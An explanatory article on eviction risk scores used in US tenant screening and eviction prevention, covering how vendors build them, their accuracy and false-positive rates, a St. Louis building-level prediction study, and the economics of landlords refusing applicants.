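# Eviction risk scores and fairness to tenants: the case for and against

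## What is an eviction risk score, and who uses one?

An eviction risk score is a number that estimates how likely a renter, or a rental building, is to end up in an eviction case or a related default such as unpaid rent. A statistical or machine-learned model calculates it from past records of debts, court cases, rents and incomes. In the United States, where most of the evidence comes from, landlords buy these scores mainly to decide which applicants to accept and on what terms. Some public agencies and charities make similar predictions to find tenants who need help before they lose their homes.

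Chloe Crawford, an artist starting a master's degree at Rutgers University, encountered the kind of score landlords use in September 2018. She had already arrived at her new building with her belongings when the landlord asked for an extra month's rent as a deposit, which brought the total to more than $1,000. According to ProPublica's *How Your Shadow Credit Score Could Decide Whether You Get an Apartment*, her credit score was 788 out of 850, high enough for a mortgage on good terms, but her tenant score was 685 out of 1,000. The screening company, LeasingDesk, attributed the demand to her credit history and the size of the rent relative to her income. Crawford showed her pay stubs to the manager, who then accepted the standard $300. She never missed a rent payment, but she left early when the pandemic came, and the owners claimed that she owed rent for breaking the lease. Whether she turned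 out to be a good risk therefore depends somewhat on what counts as a bad outcome.

### From the application fee to the answer

The applicant usually pays for screening. Landlords often spend the application fee on a screening report, according to *Consumer Snapshot* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. The landlord's software sends the applicant's details to a screening company, which searches its databases for records that seem to match the name, date of birth and addresses. The match can be wrong. Chris Robinson, 75, lost his fee and an apartment in a California senior community after a screening program gave him a low score. He later learned that the score reflected a littering conviction belonging to a 33-year-old man in Texas with the same name, according to the lawsuit described in The Lever's *Artificial Intelligence Is Making the Housing Crisis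 Worse*.

CDIA's *Comment to Tenant Screening Request for Information* (2023) describes the next steps in detail. It is a letter to two federal agencies from the Consumer Data Industry Association, the screening companies' trade body. The landlord chooses settings in advance, such as a minimum credit score or a minimum income relative to the rent. The screening company's software compares the report with those settings and may mark an item green or red. Many landlords keep the report from their front-line staff, who may see only a message such as "User Criteria Not Met". The landlord then approves the applicant, declines them, or approves them on conditions, as happened to Crawford.

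CDIA says the landlord makes the decision, and screening companies typically write their contracts that way. It adds that landlords regularly override the first recommendation. Bob Withers, a retired manager of thousands of apartments in Maryland and Virginia, told ProPublica that he typically did so several times a month, often for people with medical debt or student loans who otherwise looked fine. Eric Dunn of the National Housing Law Project, who litigates for tenants, said the companies tell a refused applicant that the landlord sets the criteria, while the landlord says the company decided. Both accounts may be partly true. A landlord who picks a cutoff once, and whose staff then follow the color on a screen, has set a general rule without considering the individual applicant.

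Federal law requires landlords to notify applicants they reject based on the report, but the notice may explain little. Kim Fuller, a state employee in Baltimore who had never been evicted, received a form with the "credit history" box highlighted in yellow and no further explanation.

### How a screening report differs from a credit report

A credit report covers borrowing and repayment, including loans, credit cards and debts in collection. A screening report often includes the same information. It adds eviction cases, usually criminal records, and sometimes income checks or interviews with former landlords. In 2017, the three big credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) stopped reporting evictions after settling lawsuits over persistent mistakes, but screening companies continued to report them.

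An ordinary credit score predicts how someone will handle credit in general. Developers of what the industry calls a lease risk score fit their model to the outcomes of past leases, such as whether the tenant defaulted or ended up in collections or an eviction. CDIA says the usual inputs are credit and rental history plus facts about the application, including the rent, the applicant's income and any guarantor, but the exact factors and methods are trade secrets. It also says criminal records typically appear separately in the report and don't affect the score, though Robinson alleges in his lawsuit that his score did include them.

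Some screening companies provide only records, others add a score, and others supply little more than a recommendation to accept or refuse. CDIA names three products as representative of lease scoring: TransUnion's ResidentScore, the SafeRent Score, and the screening service of RealPage, the Texas property-software firm that owns LeasingDesk. The SafeRent Score is the best known from litigation because Mary Louis sued after a landlord that used it refused her, Shelterforce (2025) reports. SafeRent has since settled the case. Hundreds of small firms operate alongside these few large ones, according to the CFPB's *Tenant Background Checks Market Report*.

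### What counts as an eviction

Eviction has several stages, and a model that predicts one may do badly on another. First, the landlord gives the tenant written notice to leave or, in some cases, to fix a breach of the lease within a set time. That time ranges from 3 to 120 days, depending on the state and the breach, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CARES Act Eviction Notice Requirements* (2026). If the tenant does neither, the landlord can file a lawsuit, known as an eviction filing, which generally creates a public record regardless of what happens afterwards.

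A hearing follows. WebJunction's *Five Phases of Eviction*, a guide for librarians, explains that a tenant who fails to appear can lose by default. If the landlord wins, the court issues an eviction judgment, an order allowing the landlord to take the home back. An officer removes the household only if the tenant still does not leave. This removal is called an executed eviction.

Many cases end before that point. The tenant may pay and remain, or leave before the hearing. The think tank New America (2026) estimated that Washington, DC, had 12,780 eviction filings in 2025 and 1,933 completed evictions in the 2025 fiscal year, or about one for every six or seven filings. The ratio will be different elsewhere.

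In *Estimating eviction prevalence across the United States*, Gromis, Fellows and colleagues (2022) estimate that landlords filed an average of about 3.6 million eviction cases a year between 2000 and 2018, or about nine for every 100 renting households. They gathered 99.9 million court records and used a statistical model to fill in counties where records were missing or unreliable. The filings involved fewer households, about 2.7 million a year or just under 7 in 100, because some landlords sue the same tenant repeatedly. More recent counts are partial but show roughly similar rates. In *Preliminary Analysis*, Hartley (2026) found 1.23 million filings in 2025, or 7.9 per 100 renter households, across the places that Princeton University's Eviction Lab tracks, which hold about a third of the country's renters.

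For anyone building a model, the filing is the convenient event to predict, since courts record it and data companies collect it. It is an imperfect stand-in for losing a home. Court data may lack the outcome of the case, as GAO's *Evictions* (2024), from the federal audit office, points out, and they miss informal evictions altogether, such as when a landlord simply changes the locks. (The records also contain plain errors, which matter a good deal to anyone they misdescribe.)

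### Applicants, sitting tenants, buildings and neighborhoods

Four different things can receive a score, and an argument that works for one often fails for another.

The main commercial use of these scores is to screen rental applicants. Screening companies sell landlords predictions of who will pay the rent. Firms that guarantee or insure the rent want similar predictions because they bear the loss if a tenant defaults. Applicants have no history in the home they are applying for, and a bad score can lead to a refusal, a larger deposit or a demand for a guarantor.

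With a sitting tenant, the landlord can also see whether this month's rent arrived. A landlord could use a prediction of trouble to offer a payment plan, or to decline to renew the lease. A city agency or a charity could use the same prediction to decide whom to call about rent assistance. The calculation may be identical in each case, but the consequences of a mistake differ. An agency that wrongly flags a tenant wastes a phone call or some of its budget, whereas a landlord who wrongly flags an applicant turns away someone who would have paid. Probably the most common mistake in arguments about scores is to defend screening by citing the good that prediction could do in preventing evictions, or to attack prevention for the harms of screening.

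Buildings are worth scoring because eviction filings are concentrated in relatively few of them. Hartley found that 100 buildings accounted for more than half of all 2025 filings in the Albuquerque and South Bend areas. A city with a few outreach workers might sensibly start with those buildings. But a building's record reflects its owner's habits as well as its tenants' finances. A raw count of filings, unlike a rate, also reflects the building's size. According to New America, the building with the most filings in Washington was a luxury development.

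Neighborhood figures are coarser still. Parts of Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, have filing rates three times the county average, according to ABC13's *Parts of Houston and Harris County have eviction filing rates 3 times* (2026), which draws on research from Rice University's Kinder Institute. These are rates of past filings, not predictions, though a planner might use them as a rough forecast when deciding where to put a legal clinic. They are little help in predicting what will happen to any one household. Even in those areas, a given renter may never be taken to court, and a landlord who refused applicants because of their current zip code would be punishing them for their neighbors' cases.

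Charities often work at both the individual and the community level. At Congress's request, HUD, the federal housing department, surveyed housing counseling agencies and asked, among other things, how they identify individuals and communities at risk of eviction. Agencies can do this without a model.

### From lists of sued tenants to models

Landlords shared information about tenants long before anyone trained a model on it. Early companies called registries collected the names of tenants whom landlords had sued and sold them to other landlords. A tenant could stay on the list even after winning in court. One such company was the U.D. Registry, named after "unlawful detainer", a legal term for an eviction suit.

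Gold (2025) writes in *Asymmetrical Tenancies* that screening expanded greatly over the last forty years as court records went online and, more recently, companies added algorithms. Much of the change seems to have come quickly. Withers told ProPublica that credit checks were still landlords' main tool when he left the industry in 2006, but that everyone he knew was using a screening company when he returned in 2010 or 2011. By 2019, an industry survey counted nearly 2,000 firms offering background checks, most of them for employers or landlords, and estimated annual revenue from tenant screening at roughly $1 billion.

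RealPage now advertises an artificial intelligence model that draws on 30 million lease outcomes. Some other scores differ little from the old list. Dunn said that some of the scoring models he had seen in litigation were so crude that a single eviction, conviction or debt was enough for a negative recommendation.

Tenant screening is clearly the norm, but it's much less clear how many applicants are scored by a model. The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, reports in *AI + Tenant Screening* that more than 90 percent of landlords require screening. That figure comes from a 2017 survey by TransUnion, which sells screening, so it deserves some caution. The CFPB, cited by Gold, estimates that a majority of landlords use screening reports. Both figures cover screening in general. CDIA concedes that market numbers for scores are not generally available, and it says that a large category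 of landlords, especially small ones, still relies on rules of thumb, interviews or instinct.

### Reading the numbers

A few statistical terms come up whenever people argue about these models, and one invented example covers most of them. Take 1,000 renting households, of which 70 will face an eviction filing in the coming year. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the event happens, is 7 percent, close to the national average that Gromis and colleagues found for households. A model gives each household a score, and the user picks a threshold, the score at which to start acting. (Products differ in direction. On LeasingDesk's scale, as with a credit score, a high number is good.)

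Suppose the model flags 200 households whose scores fall on the risky side of the threshold, and 50 of them later face a filing. Those 50 are a respectable share of the 70 households that face a filing, but the other 150 flagged households are false positives, meaning that they never face one. The model's precision, which is the share of flagged households that do face a filing, is therefore 50 out of 200, or 25 percent.

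AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well the model ranks households by risk. It is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen household that will face a filing as riskier than a randomly chosen one that won't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. If the model in the example only sorted households into flagged and unflagged, its AUC would be about 0.78, with ties counting half.

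If the same model works as well on 1,000 households where only 14 will face a filing, it will catch 10 of them and wrongly flag about 159 others. The AUC is still 0.78, but precision drops to about 6 percent. A seller can therefore truthfully quote a decent AUC for a tool whose warnings are nearly always false in a particular building.

Disparate impact is the legal term for a rule that harms one group more than another, whatever the intent. For example, a landlord might refuse everyone below a certain score without ever asking about race. If the rule turns away 30 of every 100 Black applicants and 15 of every 100 white applicants, it rejects Black applicants at twice the rate. In some settings that is unlawful unless the landlord can justify the rule.

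CDIA, making the industry's case, argues that a score fitted to real lease outcomes and applied to everyone in the same way predicts default better than a credit score or a landlord's gut feeling, and leaves less room for prejudice. The Leadership Conference and other critics respond that the scores make faulty records, stripped of their context, look like reliable predictions, and that they shut out people who would have been good tenants, disproportionately Black and disabled renters.

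## How is a score built, and how often is it wrong?

Whether a score predicts trouble as well as the industry says depends on how the developer defines trouble, and on other choices that applicants rarely hear about.

### Choosing the outcome

A developer first chooses which event to predict and over what period. TransUnion's ResidentScore estimates the chance that a renter will face eviction or "skip" (leave owing money) within 12 months, according to the press release for the 2019 version, *Property Managers Gain Greater Predictive Power to Help Further Decrease Future Evictions*. SafeRent chose a broader target. GlobeSt's *SafeRent Focuses on Small Multifamily Owners* (2001) described an early model that predicted eviction, skipping or owing money at move-out, and SafeRent Solutions' own page, *Predictive Scoring Model*, also mentions property damage.

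Each definition of a bad tenant has a drawback. Missed rent is closest to what worries a landlord, but usually only the landlord has the record. Filings are convenient, but a filing happens only when a landlord decides to sue, and some landlords sue over debts that others would tolerate. A judgment, unless entered by default, is somewhat better evidence that the tenant owed the money, but judgments are rarer, so the developer has fewer examples. Chloe Crawford could count as a bad tenant under a definition that includes money owed at move-out, but not under one limited to eviction.

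The definition also changes how alarming a low score looks. TransUnion's *Collection Records are Highly Predictive of Resident Behavior* (2016) reported an eviction rate of 12.3 percent for the lowest scorers, those between 350 and 449. Its *Risk Levels of Rental Applicants Improving, But Property Managers Still Face Challenges* (2018) reported a rate of 41.9 percent for everyone below 540, but that rate counts skips as well as evictions over 15 months. The samples also differ, so the higher rate isn't evidence that low scorers became riskier.

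### Choosing the inputs

For each past lease, the developer then collects facts that were available when the tenant applied. SmartMove, TransUnion's service for small landlords, lists five kinds of credit information behind the ResidentScore. *What is a Resident Score?*, a help page from RentSpree, which offers the score to its customers, gives their weights: payment history (30 percent), use of available credit (26 percent), length of credit history (21 percent), amount of credit (13 percent) and recent applications for credit (10 percent). These add up to 100 percent, which leaves nothing for the rental data that RentSpree says the score also includes. TransUnion's *Rental Applications Are Down*, a recent marketing piece, mentions more than 1,500 attributes and data from 2.7 million renters but does not list the attributes. Inman's *TransUnion revamps renter screening model* (2019) noted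 that the company had declined to name its variables that year too.

SafeRent says its score uses unpaid rental debts, subprime credit, eviction history and the credit report. MyRental, SafeRent's brand for small landlords, also used bankruptcies and details from the application, according to its *Scoring Model*. According to GlobeSt's *AI Screening More Accurately Determines High Risk Renters* (2019), RealPage combined its database of lease outcomes with detailed consumer financial data from other firms.

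Dallas Innovates reported that RealPage's model does not use the ratio of rent to income, which the company considers a poor guide, and relies instead on whether people have paid their rent in the past. The year before RealPage released that model, its LeasingDesk service had counted the same ratio against Crawford.

Upturn (2023), a nonprofit that campaigns against tenant screening, reviewed sample reports and marketing materials and concluded that most scores rely mainly on credit, eviction and criminal histories, along with income.

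### Fitting, testing and scaling

Training searches for the combination of inputs that best separates leases that ended badly from the rest. A simple model gives each input a fixed weight. A decision tree splits the cases repeatedly, for example by whether the applicant has a recent debt in collections and then by how much credit they use, so it can pick up combinations that fixed weights miss. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) argues that the choice of outcome, candidate inputs and training data almost completely determines the formula. If so, those choices deserve most of the scrutiny.

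A flexible model can fit the quirks of its training data and then fail on new cases, so the developer has to test it on cases held back from training. The same work gives the example of the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings in which Netflix released one set of data to the competitors and judged their models on another that it kept private. For a rental score, the test leases should also be more recent than the training leases, because a landlord will use the score on future applicants and the rental market may have changed by then.

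The raw output is usually a number between 0 and 1. Vendors convert it to a scale like a credit score's, such as 350 to 850 for the ResidentScore or 200 to 800 for MyRental's older score. The conversion keeps applicants in the same order, so it doesn't change the AUC. But it hides the probability, so a landlord who reads "545" can't tell whether it means a 5 percent or a 25 percent chance of trouble unless the vendor publishes the rate for that band.

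### From a number to an answer

The landlord's threshold then determines whether the score leads to acceptance, denial or acceptance on conditions. SafeRent sold "affordable", "market" and "no-credit" versions of its score, according to the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) from Mary Louis's lawsuit. A landlord could change the decision for the same applicant by moving the threshold or buying a different version.

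SmartMove tells landlords that there is no single cutoff for its score, but other companies suggest one. RentRedi's *TransUnion Credit Report*, a help page for users of its landlord software, labels scores of 538 to 559 "Low Accept" and scores of 560 and up "Accept", which it describes as low risk. In TransUnion's 2018 figures, 17.7 percent of tenants who scored between 560 and 579 had an eviction or a skip within 15 months. TransUnion has revised the score since then, so that band may now be safer. Still, a landlord who sees "low risk" would probably expect a much lower rate than 17.7 percent.

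### What the vendors claim

TransUnion has published several figures for how much its score improves on an ordinary credit score. It gave 16 percent in its 2019 release, has told small landlords that the score predicts evictions 15 percent better, and gives 7 percent in its recent marketing. TransUnion doesn't define "better" in these claims. If it refers to AUC and a credit score has an AUC of 0.70, a 7 percent improvement would bring that to about 0.75. If it refers to evictions caught at some cutoff and a credit score catches 50 of every 100, TransUnion's score would catch 53 or 54. Neither measure shows how many good tenants the landlord would refuse. TransUnion's *TruVision Resident Score* claims that the latest version predicts better than rent-to-income ratios, prior evictions or bankruptcies, but gives no numbers.

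SafeRent's page makes a weaker claim, that leases with higher scores are, on average, less likely to cause a loss. Almost any score that predicts slightly better than chance would fit that description. It's unclear how widely landlords still use this score. The company's small-landlord site now offers the TU Rental Score, which has the same 350 to 850 scale and the same five credit factors as the ResidentScore, according to MyRental's *TU Rental Score*. SafeRent Solutions tells renters that some of its clients use VantageScore 4.0, a general credit score. CFPB's *SafeRent Solutions*, an entry in the federal regulator's directory, still lists the company as a provider of a resident risk score.

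RealPage claims that its model outperforms every other model in the industry. Its study, *AI Screening*, compares the model only with RealPage's previous one, across 487 properties and 130,000 units, so it can't show how the model compares with competitors' models. RealPage also reported that skips and evictions fell by 38 percent in a year at one large landlord. But a landlord can cut evictions even with a crude score by refusing more people. RealPage's *From “Ability to Pay” to “Willingness to Pay”* partly answers this objection. It reports that a company managing 40,000 units accepted almost 8 percent more tenants while its bad debt fell by a third. This is the right sort of evidence, but it comes from one client, chosen by RealPage. The pandemic may also have affected the results, because RealPage introduced the model in spring 2019 and used more than a year of data, which would extend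 into the period when governments restricted evictions.

No independent validation of the ResidentScore, the SafeRent Score or RealPage's model appears to be public. The Louis settlement comes closest to requiring one. SafeRent denied wrongdoing but agreed that for five years it would not give landlords a revised SafeRent Score for applicants with housing vouchers (a public rent subsidy) unless an outside body, by default the National Fair Housing Alliance, finds the score valid for them. The condition doesn't cover applicants without vouchers. A federal court gave the settlement final approval in November 2024 (Bloomberg Law, *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved*, 2024).

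### A rough check on one commercial score

TransUnion's 2018 release contains enough data to estimate how often the ResidentScore was wrong. One table gives the share of renters in each score band, and another, from a study of more than 500,000 move-ins, gives the share in each band who skipped or lost their home to eviction within 15 months. Together, they imply that about 90 of every 1,000 renters had one of these outcomes and that the AUC was roughly 0.82. The score therefore ranked renters respectably well, which suggests that critics who treat such scores as noise are wrong, at least about this one. The table below shows the results if a landlord refused everyone under a given score.

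| Refuse everyone scoring below | Refused, per 1,000 renters | Of those, later evicted or skipped | Of those, neither | Share of all bad outcomes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 540 | 60 | 25 | 35 | 28% |
| 560 | 110 | 38 | 72 | 42% |
| 580 | 230 | 59 | 171 | 65% |
| 600 | 340 | 74 | 266 | 82% |

Even if landlords refused only renters scoring below 540, the narrowest definition of "high risk", most of the people refused would not have caused a bad outcome. In the same release, TransUnion suggested that some landlords consider tightening their criteria. Raising the cutoff from 540 to 580 would avoid 34 more bad outcomes per 1,000 renters, but it would also turn away 136 more people who would have caused none, or four for each bad outcome avoided.

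A prior eviction by itself is a weaker signal. In its 2016 analysis of nearly 200 properties, TransUnion found one in the records of 21.7 percent of evicted residents and 5.5 percent of the others. The company called this highly predictive. But suppose that 40 of every 1,000 tenants face eviction, in line with the 4 percent TransUnion gave in 2019. About 9 of those 40 would have a prior eviction, and so would about 53 of the other 960. A landlord who refused all 62 would be wrong about 86 percent of them and would still miss 31 of the 40 evictions. The credit bureau Experian's *RentBureau® Consumer Profile* describes a more extreme group, "serial skippers", and puts the chance that they will default again at 35 percent, so by that estimate about two thirds will not.

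### The applicants nobody observes

These calculations, like the data that vendors train on, cover only people whom a landlord accepted. Nobody knows how the refused applicants would have behaved in the homes they didn't get. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists credit repayment, hiring, child welfare and policing among the fields where researchers have found it.

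Say 100 people with scores below 540 apply for apartments. Landlords accept 20 of them, and 8 of the 20 default, a rate of 40 percent. The true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 8 percent, if none of the other 80 would have defaulted, to 88 percent, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the lease data can't narrow the range without some assumption about why landlords chose those 20.

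Landlords who accepted low-scoring applicants probably chose the safer ones, such as people with a guarantor or a good explanation for an old debt. If so, the applicants they refused were riskier than those they accepted, and TransUnion's 41.9 percent is too low for low scorers as a whole. The figure could also be too high. Landlords who accept very low scores may charge more than their tenants can afford, or may sue sooner, and the same people might have done better elsewhere.

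A vendor could learn more by persuading landlords to accept a few randomly chosen applicants from just below the threshold, or by comparing landlords with different thresholds. A growing technical literature also examines what can be learned without such experiments. For instance, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies how to judge an algorithm's accuracy and fairness when some outcomes are missing in this way. In ordinary use, though, an applicant who is mistakenly refused never signs the lease, so no later record shows that the model was wrong.

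### Predicting filings at buildings in St. Louis

Scoring buildings avoids much of this problem, because a building stays in the data even when its tenants change. *Beyond Eviction Prediction* (Mashiat, DiChristofano and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed public test of an eviction model, scores buildings in St. Louis City and the neighboring St. Louis County, Missouri. The researchers worked with local service providers and a civic technology firm to help caseworkers find tenants at risk, so their results apply only indirectly to commercial screening.

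The researchers mapped 45,197 eviction filings from January 2019 through February 2023 to 15,349 properties and couldn't match another 4,351 filings to a property. They left out single-unit properties, where landlords file less than a quarter as often as at multi-unit ones. That left 26,770 properties with usable owner information. For each property, the models predicted whether a landlord would file at least one eviction case there in the next three months.

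The researchers added information in three layers. The first was past filings at the property, counted by month and quarter. The second was census data on the surrounding area, including incomes, rents, poverty and racial makeup. The third described the owner: whether it was a business, whether it lived on site or out of state, how many local properties it held, and whether it had used one of the lawyers who file the most eviction cases.

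They tried three algorithms on each layer. A random forest averages many decision trees, XGBoost builds trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the ones before, and a neural network passes the inputs through layers of adjustable weights. The researchers trained one set of models on 2019 data and another on 2021 data, which made 18 models in all, and tested them on later periods. These are the AUCs for XGBoost, the best performer:

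| Trained on | Tested on | Properties with a filing | Past filings only | Plus neighborhood | Plus owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Nov 2019–Jan 2020 | 3.2% | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 2019 | Nov 2020–Jan 2021 | 1.9% | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 2019 | Nov 2021–Jan 2022 | 2.1% | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 2021 | Nov 2022–Jan 2023 | 1.9% | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The choice of algorithm hardly mattered, as all three scored between 0.88 and 0.92 when given all the information. The choice of inputs mattered much more, and it also determined how well a model performed when the pandemic disrupted the courts. The 2019 model based only on past filings fell from 0.76 to 0.71, while the full model improved slightly.

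### What the owner data adds

The jump to 0.89 gives some support to the idea that eviction risk depends on landlords as much as on tenants. If a model predicts filings better once it includes the owner's lawyer and the size of the owner's holdings, then a filing on a tenant's record probably depends in part on whom they rented from. A screening company that counts the filing against the tenant, with no information about that landlord, attributes it entirely to the tenant.

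The St. Louis result is weaker support for this than it first appears, because Mashiat and colleagues count the number of units in the building as an owner characteristic. A 200-unit complex is far more likely than a duplex to have at least one filing in three months, even if every tenant and landlord behaves identically. The researchers point out that buildings of similar size still received quite different scores, so size isn't the whole explanation. But the study doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of the owner's habits. Owners who file often may also rent to poorer tenants, a difference that neighborhood averages would miss.

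### The outreach simulation

The researchers then asked whether better prediction would help a team of caseworkers. They used the scores for November 2022 through January 2023 to choose 2,299 properties, planned an efficient route and allowed six minutes for each door. Knocking on all 101,119 doors would take more than 10,000 hours. They counted how many of the eviction filings in those months were at properties on the route, and compared this with other ways of spending the same time.

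| How caseworkers choose properties | Properties visited | Filings found |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2,299 | 936 |
| Model with past filings and neighborhood data | 4,000 | 919 |
| Every rental property in the neighborhoods with the most recent filings | 11,460 | 863 |
| Properties with the most recent filings | 13,122 | 731 |
| Model with past filings only | 1,711 | 677 |

The full model found 8.5 percent more filings than canvassing whole neighborhoods and 28 percent more than going by each property's recent filings. The improvement over neighborhood canvassing is modest, and a city would have to weigh it against the work of linking court, tax and census records. The model that used only past filings did worse than simply sorting properties by those filings. Adding the owner data, which had raised the AUC by five points, found only 17 more filings. It also shifted visits toward larger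 buildings, raising the average from 24 units to 44, which fits the suspicion that building size accounts for part of the improvement in AUC.

The study simulated caseworker visits and did not carry any out. It counted eviction filings at the properties a caseworker would have reached, but it can't show that a visit would have prevented them. Mashiat and colleagues warn that their approach favors large complexes and could neglect tenants in small buildings. They also note a possible feedback loop, in which visits uncover problems that then attract more visits.

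*Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) goes a little further than earlier work. It calibrates its property scores so that a score of 0.2 corresponds to roughly a 20 percent chance of eviction, then assumes that canvassing a property cuts that chance by 30, 50 or 70 percent. Under these assumptions, targeting the riskiest properties beats untargeted canvassing, and the advantage grows with the assumed effect. Like the earlier work, it does not measure how much a visit actually helps.

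### Most of the flagged buildings were false positives

The St. Louis scores needed that kind of adjustment. Mashiat and colleagues sorted the properties into four bands for the last test period. Multiplying their percentages by the 26,770 properties gives approximate counts:

| Band | Raw score | Properties | With a filing within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | above 0.8 | 260 | 160 (61%) |
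| Medium | 0.2 to 0.8 | 2,030 | 180 (9%) |
| Low | 0.05 to 0.2 | 5,910 | 60 (1%) |
| Very low | up to 0.05 | 18,550 | 60 (0.3%) |

Only 9 percent of properties in the medium band had a filing, so reading a score of 0.5 as a 50 percent chance greatly overstates the risk. One likely reason is a training setting that counted each property with a filing five times, which raises the raw scores.

The caseworkers' route covered the high and medium bands. Of its 2,299 properties, roughly 340 had a filing within three months, so about 85 percent were false positives. Those 340 were about three quarters of all the properties where a landlord filed. The share of false positives was high despite an AUC of 0.89 because filings were so rare. Restricting the visits to the high band would cut that share to 39 percent but miss about two thirds of the properties with a filing.

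The paper also reports an "eviction discovery rate" of 40.7 percent, which is the number of filings divided by the number of properties visited (936 over 2,299). A reader could easily mistake this for the model's precision, but the rate includes every filing at a building, and buildings with any filings had nearly three on average.

### A needless visit and a needless refusal

A score that is wrong for 85 percent of the buildings it flags may still be acceptable for an outreach program. At six minutes a door, visiting a wrongly flagged building of average size takes a caseworker a little over four hours. The program is worth running if reaching one building before a filing is worth more than the time spent on about six wrongly flagged ones. Some of those visits will still be useful, since a tenant who faces no filing this winter may want to know where to get help with the rent.

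A needless refusal does far more harm. The applicant loses the home and the fee, which averages $35 to $50 depending on the renter's race, according to a Zillow study that Upturn cites. The next landlord may buy the same score and make the same mistake, so one error can affect an applicant's whole search. The landlord sets the threshold and bears the cost of a default or an empty apartment, but none of the applicant's losses. A fair threshold for refusing people would therefore need much higher precision than one for offering help, and it's hard to see how a vendor could show that it met this standard while its tests remain private.

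A vendor also can't cite the St. Louis model's accuracy for this purpose. Much of its AUC of 0.89 comes from distinguishing between types of building. Every household in a building gets the same score, so the model's AUC among those households is exactly 0.5, no better than chance. The 936 filings on the caseworkers' route were spread over 101,119 homes, fewer than one per hundred homes in those three months.

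## What do landlords gain from screening, and do renters share the gain?

Landlords have good reason to turn some applicants away, because one tenant who stops paying can cost them more than a good tenant earns them. The industry's best argument for screening depends on renters as a group gaining too, which is less obvious.

### What nonpayment costs

Landlords rarely share their financial records with researchers. *Nonpayment and Eviction in the Rental Housing Market* (Humphries, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) uses ledgers from property management firms in low-income neighborhoods of the Midwest. The ledgers cover almost 6,000 tenants between 2015 and 2019, more than half of them in Chicago. They show what each tenant owed and paid every month, how long homes stood empty and when the landlord went to court. They also include missed rent that never led to a court filing, which court records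 can't show.

Half the tenants fell at least a month behind at some point. Those without a housing voucher paid 86 percent of the rent they owed, so landlords lost a larger share than lenders usually lose on credit cards or mortgages. About 14 percent of all tenants left owing five months' rent or more, and 3 percent never paid any rent. Landlords started eviction cases against 24 percent of tenants.

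Landlords usually waited to act until the tenant owed at least two months' rent. Waiting often worked early on, since 39 percent of tenants who fell one month behind later repaid everything, compared with 11 percent of those who reached two months and 3 percent of those who reached three.

Humphries and colleagues used this waiting to estimate how costly landlords find an eviction. In their model, a landlord sees each month whether the rent arrived, updates a belief about how reliable the tenant is, and then either files for eviction or waits. The more filing costs, the longer it makes sense to wait. They fitted the model to 1,814 tenancies in and around Chicago with rents of $600 to $1,000 and no vouchers, and estimated the cost at about $2,000, or two to three months' rent. This covers court and lawyers' fees, expected damage to the home, and the landlord's own time and distress. It excludes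 unpaid rent and the rent lost while the home is vacant after an eviction, which averages about two months.

The estimate depends a lot on the model. It falls to about $700 with two types of tenant instead of three, and rises to about $3,300 if landlords know each tenant's type from the start. The three-type version fits the data better than the two-type one, so two to three months is a reasonable central figure, though it is inferred from behavior rather than calculated from invoices.

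The model also suggests that landlords mostly went to court against tenants who would not have caught up. About 15 percent of the tenants they filed against would have missed no more than two of the next 12 rents if they had stayed. That is probably an upper limit, because the researchers assumed that landlords knew only their tenants' payment records. A landlord who had also heard about a lost job would have chosen more accurately whom to file against.

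These were all professional managers, many with hundreds of homes, who can spread a loss across their other tenants. Someone who owns a duplex and lives in one half loses all the rental income when the tenant in the other half stops paying. The case for caution is strongest for owners like these. The screening industry itself says they are the most likely to rely on interviews and instinct instead of scores.

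### When refusing pays

A little algebra shows how much risk a landlord should accept. Let *m* be what the landlord clears on a tenancy that goes well, *L* the loss on one that ends in default, and *p* the applicant's chance of default. Accepting the applicant is worth (1 − *p*)*m* − *pL* on average. If refusing is worth nothing, the landlord should refuse whenever that amount is negative, which happens when

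*p* > *m* / (*m* + *L*)

If a good tenancy earns two months' rent and a bad one loses five, the cutoff is 2/7, or about 29 percent.

Those values are realistic. In the Midwestern ledgers, tenants who faced an eviction case stayed about 14 months and left owing about three and a half months' rent. The eviction costs the landlord another two and a half months' rent, and the extra vacancy about half a month's. If the landlord would otherwise have made a profit of two months' rent over that time, the unpaid rent and these costs turn that into a loss of roughly four and a half months' rent.

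Refusing an applicant usually loses the landlord money if the home then sits empty while the mortgage and taxes fall due, and gains money if a better applicant is waiting. If refusing is worth *V*, the cutoff becomes (*m* − *V*) / (*m* + *L*). By TransUnion's 2018 figures, about 9 percent of renters turned out badly, so an average applicant is worth 0.91 × 2 − 0.09 × 5, or 1.37 months' rent. The last column below applies each cutoff to the default rates in TransUnion's score bands.

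| If the landlord refuses | Value of refusing, in months' rent | Refuse when the risk exceeds | Refuse ResidentScores below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The home sits empty and costs a month's rent | −1 | 43% | no band |
| The landlord breaks even | 0 | 29% | 540 |
| An average applicant moves in after two weeks | 0.87 | 16% | 580 |
| An average applicant moves in at once | 1.37 | 9% | 600 |

A renter who scores 565 is acceptable in the first two rows but not in the last two, with the same history. When there are many applicants, the landlord only needs to compare their risk.

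A score is also worth more to a landlord who has a line of applicants. A landlord who breaks even on a refusal and turns away everyone below 540 gains about 0.05 of a month's rent per applicant, compared with accepting everyone. A landlord with a line of applicants who turns away everyone below 600 raises the return on each tenancy from 1.37 to about 1.83 months' rent, a gain of nearly half a month's rent. That gain, from a report the applicant usually pays for, helps explain why landlords in busy markets screen, and the rule gives them little reason to be lenient.

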